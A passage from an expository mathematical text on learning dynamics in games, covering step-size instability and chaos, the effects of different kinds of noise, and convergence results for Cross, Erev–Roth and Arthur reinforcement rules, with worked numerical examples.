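| Growth | x [1 + δp(1 − x)] / [1 + δx(1 − x)] | 1 / [1 + δp(1 − p)] |
| Imitation | x + δx(1 − x)(p − x) | 1 − δp(1 − p) |
| Exponential weights | x / [x + (1 − x) exp(δ(x − p))] | 1 − δp(1 − p) |

The last column shows how the three rules differ. Under growth, the factor is always between 0 and 1, so the population approaches p at any step size. Larger steps bring it there faster, and in the limit of large δ the first formula tends to p, so the population reaches equilibrium in one generation. Under the other two rules, a large δ makes the factor negative, so the share overshoots p. When δ exceeds 2/(p(1 − p)), the factor is below −1 and each overshoot near p is larger than the last.

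Take p = 0.45, so that A earns 0.45 against B and B earns 0.55 against A. The threshold is 2/(0.45 × 0.55), or about 8.08. With δ = 10 and a start of 0.2, the share of A develops like this:

| Round | Growth | Imitation | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Long run | 0.45 | 0.22 and 0.62 in turn | 0.11 and 0.79 in turn |

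Only the product of step and payoff matters, so a step of 10 is less extreme than it sounds. Boltzmann learners with β = 1 who update once per unit of time and face payoffs of 4.5 and 5.5 follow the last column exactly.

Still larger steps produce chaos. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos use Li and Yorke's definition, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely often. A cycle of period three is enough to prove chaos in this sense. With p = 0.45, the two-point cycle under imitation is replaced by a longer one at a step of about 10.5, and a cycle of period three appears at about 12.5. For exponential weights, the corresponding steps are about 25 and 55.5.

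How much of this can happen depends on the position of the equilibrium.

- Imitation has a largest possible step, the smaller of 4/p² and 4/(1 − p)², beyond which shares could leave the range from 0 to 1. It is 13.2 when p = 0.45. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, imitation converges at every step up to the maximum. If p is between them, the equilibrium becomes unstable above 2/(p(1 − p)), and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove chaos near the maximum step for p between about 0.444 and 0.556.
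- Exponential weights have no largest step. The equilibrium is unstable above 2/(p(1 − p)) for every p, and the process becomes chaotic at large enough steps unless p is exactly 1/2. In that case almost every start leads to a cycle between two values that are equally far from 1/2.

The hawk–dove game fits this scheme once constants are subtracted from its payoffs, which leaves payoff differences unchanged. A dove then earns 1 against a hawk and a hawk earns 2 against a dove, so p = 1/3. Because these payoffs add to 3, the threshold for exponential weights falls from 9 to 3. Imitators in this game converge at every permitted step size.

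The limit's prediction about the time average of x holds even when play is chaotic. Under exponential weights, the log-odds of A change by δ(p − x) in each round. They stay bounded because they fall whenever x is above p and rise whenever it is below. The average of p − x over many rounds must therefore shrink to zero, so the time average of x is the equilibrium p, even though the players might never be near it.

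### Noise in observed payoffs

Even when the steps are small, the learner may see the payoff of every action with a random error that averages zero. Bravo and Mertikopoulos model this in continuous time by adding such errors to the scores. They prove that dominated actions still die out with probability one, and that a strict equilibrium still attracts learners who start close to it, however strong the noise. Convergence is no longer certain, but its probability approaches one as the learners start closer to the equilibrium. They also prove that any state to which play converges with positive probability is a Nash equilibrium.

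Dominated actions die out because a consistent payoff difference accumulates in proportion to time, while random errors accumulate roughly in proportion to the square root of time. Suppose the two actions pay 3 and 1, β = 1, both actions start out equally likely, and each score picks up an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 in the first unit of time.

| Time | Average lead of the better action's score | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the learner favours the worse action |
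|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.1 | 39% |
| 25 | 50 | 35 | 8% |
| 100 | 200 | 71 | 0.2% |

The average time until the worse action's probability first falls to 1 per cent is 2.3 units, the same as without noise, although with noise the probability can rise again afterwards. Bravo and Mertikopoulos give a general bound on this average time that is also independent of the noise level.

Noise changes the best choice of β. Without noise, a constant β keeps the learner's total loss relative to the best single action below a fixed bound. With noise, the bound that Bravo and Mertikopoulos prove requires β to shrink, ideally like 1/√t, and the bound then grows slightly faster than √t. They conjecture, but could not prove, that a constant β can let the loss grow in proportion to time. However, a large constant β eliminates dominated actions fastest.

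#### Shocks to growth

Biologists usually put the noise in the growth rates instead. *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2005) analyses Fudenberg and Harris's model, in which weather and similar events affect the growth rate of everyone who uses a given strategy. These fluctuations lower long-run growth. For example, if good and bad years are equally likely, a population that doubles in good years and halves in bad ones grows by an average factor of 1.25 a year, but one good year and one bad year return it to its original size. If strategy i has payoff f_i and its growth rate fluctuates with standard deviation σ_i, then the log of the number of its users, ln n_i, rises at an average rate of f_i − σ_i²/2.

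Without noise, the logarithms of the counts in a growing population behave exactly like the scores of a full-feedback Boltzmann learner. They no longer match when there is noise, because the score of a learner who observes payoffs with noise still rises at f_i on average, with no deduction for the noise. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (2009) derives the noisy learner's equation, which differs from the one for growth shocks.

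The difference can reverse the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite Imhof's result that cooperation takes over with probability one if half the difference between the two variances, (σ_D² − σ_C²)/2, exceeds the larger of the two gains from defecting. With the payoffs used here, those gains are 5 − 3 = 2 and 1 − 0 = 1. If cooperators grow without noise (σ_C = 0), defectors die out once σ_D is above 2. At σ_D = 2.5, for example, the deduction σ_D²/2 is about 3.1, which exceeds both gains. Noise of the same size in a learner's observations would not keep the learner cooperating.

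#### Shocks to the payoffs that imitators compare

*Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) studies a third kind of noise, random shocks to the payoffs that imitators compare when deciding whom to copy. Strict equilibria remain stable at any noise level. Dominated strategies die out if the noise is low but can survive forever if it is high.

The case of two strategies with fixed payoffs shows why. Let Δ be the lead of the better strategy and σ the standard deviation of the shocks to that lead. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, gives the average rate of change of its log-odds as

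Δ − σ²(1 − 2x)/2,

where x is its share. When the better strategy is rare, this is close to Δ − σ²/2, and when it is common, close to Δ + σ²/2. The noise works against whichever strategy is rare. With payoffs of 3 and 1, Δ is 2, so if σ exceeds 2, a population in which almost everyone uses the worse strategy tends to stay that way. Mertikopoulos and Viossat find that the problem disappears if members compare accumulated payoffs instead of current ones.

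#### Mixed equilibria under noise

Noisy observation also matters where the replicator equation never settles. In Matching Pennies, the total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the even mix stays constant under the equation, and the players' strategies circle that mix. With independent errors of size σ in every score and β = 1, the divergence grows on average at the rate σ²[x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)], where x and y are the players' probabilities of showing heads. This rate is always positive, so play drifts away from the even mix.

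Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, prove a general result that they sum up as "uncertainty favors extremes". In any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, and does so infinitely often. Play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, so it does not converge in a game without one. Bravo and Mertikopoulos show that the time averages of play still converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action.

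### Noise from the learner's own choices

A learner that sees only its own payoffs has noisy updates even if those payoffs are exact, because it samples its actions at random. The noise is large with importance weighting and small under Cross's rule, but it persists as long as the step size is constant.

According to Ianni, Börgers and Sarin prove that Cross learners with a constant step end up playing a pure strategy with probability one in any game, and that they can reach any pure state from any mixed start. Suppose a win in Matching Pennies gives 0.75 and a loss 0.25, which keeps payoffs within the range the rule requires. Under the replicator equation, the players' strategies cycle forever, but the learners must end in a pure state. Because the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, one of them ends up losing every round and never switching.

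In the single-learner example with payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25, each round spent on the worse action reduces the probability of choosing the better one by a fraction 0.25θ. Starting at x_1 = 0.2, the chance of never trying the better action is 43 per cent with θ = 1, about 1 in 4,700 with θ = 0.1, and negligible but not zero with θ = 0.01.

#### Steps that shrink

One remedy is to let the steps shrink, so that the noise fades. In the Erev–Roth rule, which chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated payoffs, the steps shrink without any tuning. W. B. Arthur proposed a variant in 1993 that rescales all the scores after each round so that their total after n rounds is nC, for some constant C, which makes the step 1/(nC). Both rules have the replicator equation as their mean dynamics, up to a change of speed, but Hopkins and Posch show that their long-run behaviour can differ.

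In one example game, each player earns 2 from action U and 1 from action D, whatever the other does. If C is below 1, Arthur's rule settles on D with positive probability. Each time the learner takes D, in round n, the probability of U is multiplied by nC/(nC + 1), so during a run of D it falls roughly like n^(−1/C). If C is below 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, and the learner may never try U again. More generally, a run on an action that pays u can last forever if u is greater than C. This agrees with Posch's result, which Hopkins and Posch report for games with two players and two actions, that convergence to an unstable state is impossible if C is greater than every payoff.

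With C = 0.5, a total score of 0.5 and an even start, the probability of U after n rounds of D is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), and the chance of never trying U is about 30 per cent. An Erev–Roth learner with the same starting scores of 0.25 each chooses U with probability 0.25/(n + 0.5) after n rounds of D. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the learner is certain to try U eventually, but it may take a long time. The chance that it has not yet tried U is about 9 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 1.5 per cent after a million.

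#### Why the boundary needs its own proof

Hopkins and Posch prove that the Erev–Roth rule, with positive payoffs and positive starting scores, converges with probability zero to any state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Earlier papers claimed parts of this result but relied on theorems that do not apply, including the global-attractor theorem behind Rustichini's proof.

Pemantle proved that a random process does not converge to an unstable rest point if noise near that point pushes it in every direction. A pure state does not meet this condition. When a learner almost always takes D, the noise shrinks with the probability of U, so the learner is rarely pushed away from D. Arthur's rule shows that convergence is possible when the condition fails, since it has the same unstable rest points and can converge to them. A theorem that uses only the differential equation therefore cannot distinguish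 the two rules.

Hopkins and Posch therefore use the rule itself. Suppose that U earns more than D but its probability tends to zero. Payoffs are bounded, so the total score Q grows at most in proportion to n, and the probability of U cannot fall faster than 1/n. The learner then takes U infinitely often, and its score S_U grows without limit. The ratio Q/S_U is one over the probability of U. Taking D raises this ratio by f_D/S_U, and taking U lowers it. Once S_U is large, the expected change is close to (f_D − f_U)/S_U, which is negative. A positive quantity with a negative expected change cannot tend to infinity, so Q/S_U cannot, and the probability of U cannot tend to zero.

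Because the steps of Erev–Roth learners shrink, the replicator equation can also approximate their behavior indefinitely near a strict equilibrium. *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement* (Ianni, 2012) shows that learners who have played n rounds and are near such an equilibrium stay within a given distance of the replicator path for all later time, with a probability of failure that falls roughly as 1/n. Cross's rule lacks this property because its steps do not shrink.

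Less has been proved beyond single decisions and strict equilibria. Hopkins and Posch prove that Erev–Roth learners almost surely reach a pure Nash equilibrium in nearly all two-player games that become games of common interest when payoffs are suitably rescaled. For two-action games whose only equilibrium is mixed, they know of a convergence proof only when the payoffs have a constant sum. They cannot extend that proof to the other games in this class by rescaling payoffs, because a rescaling that preserves the paths of the standard replicator equation still changes how much each player earns, and so how fast each Erev–Roth learner's steps shrink.
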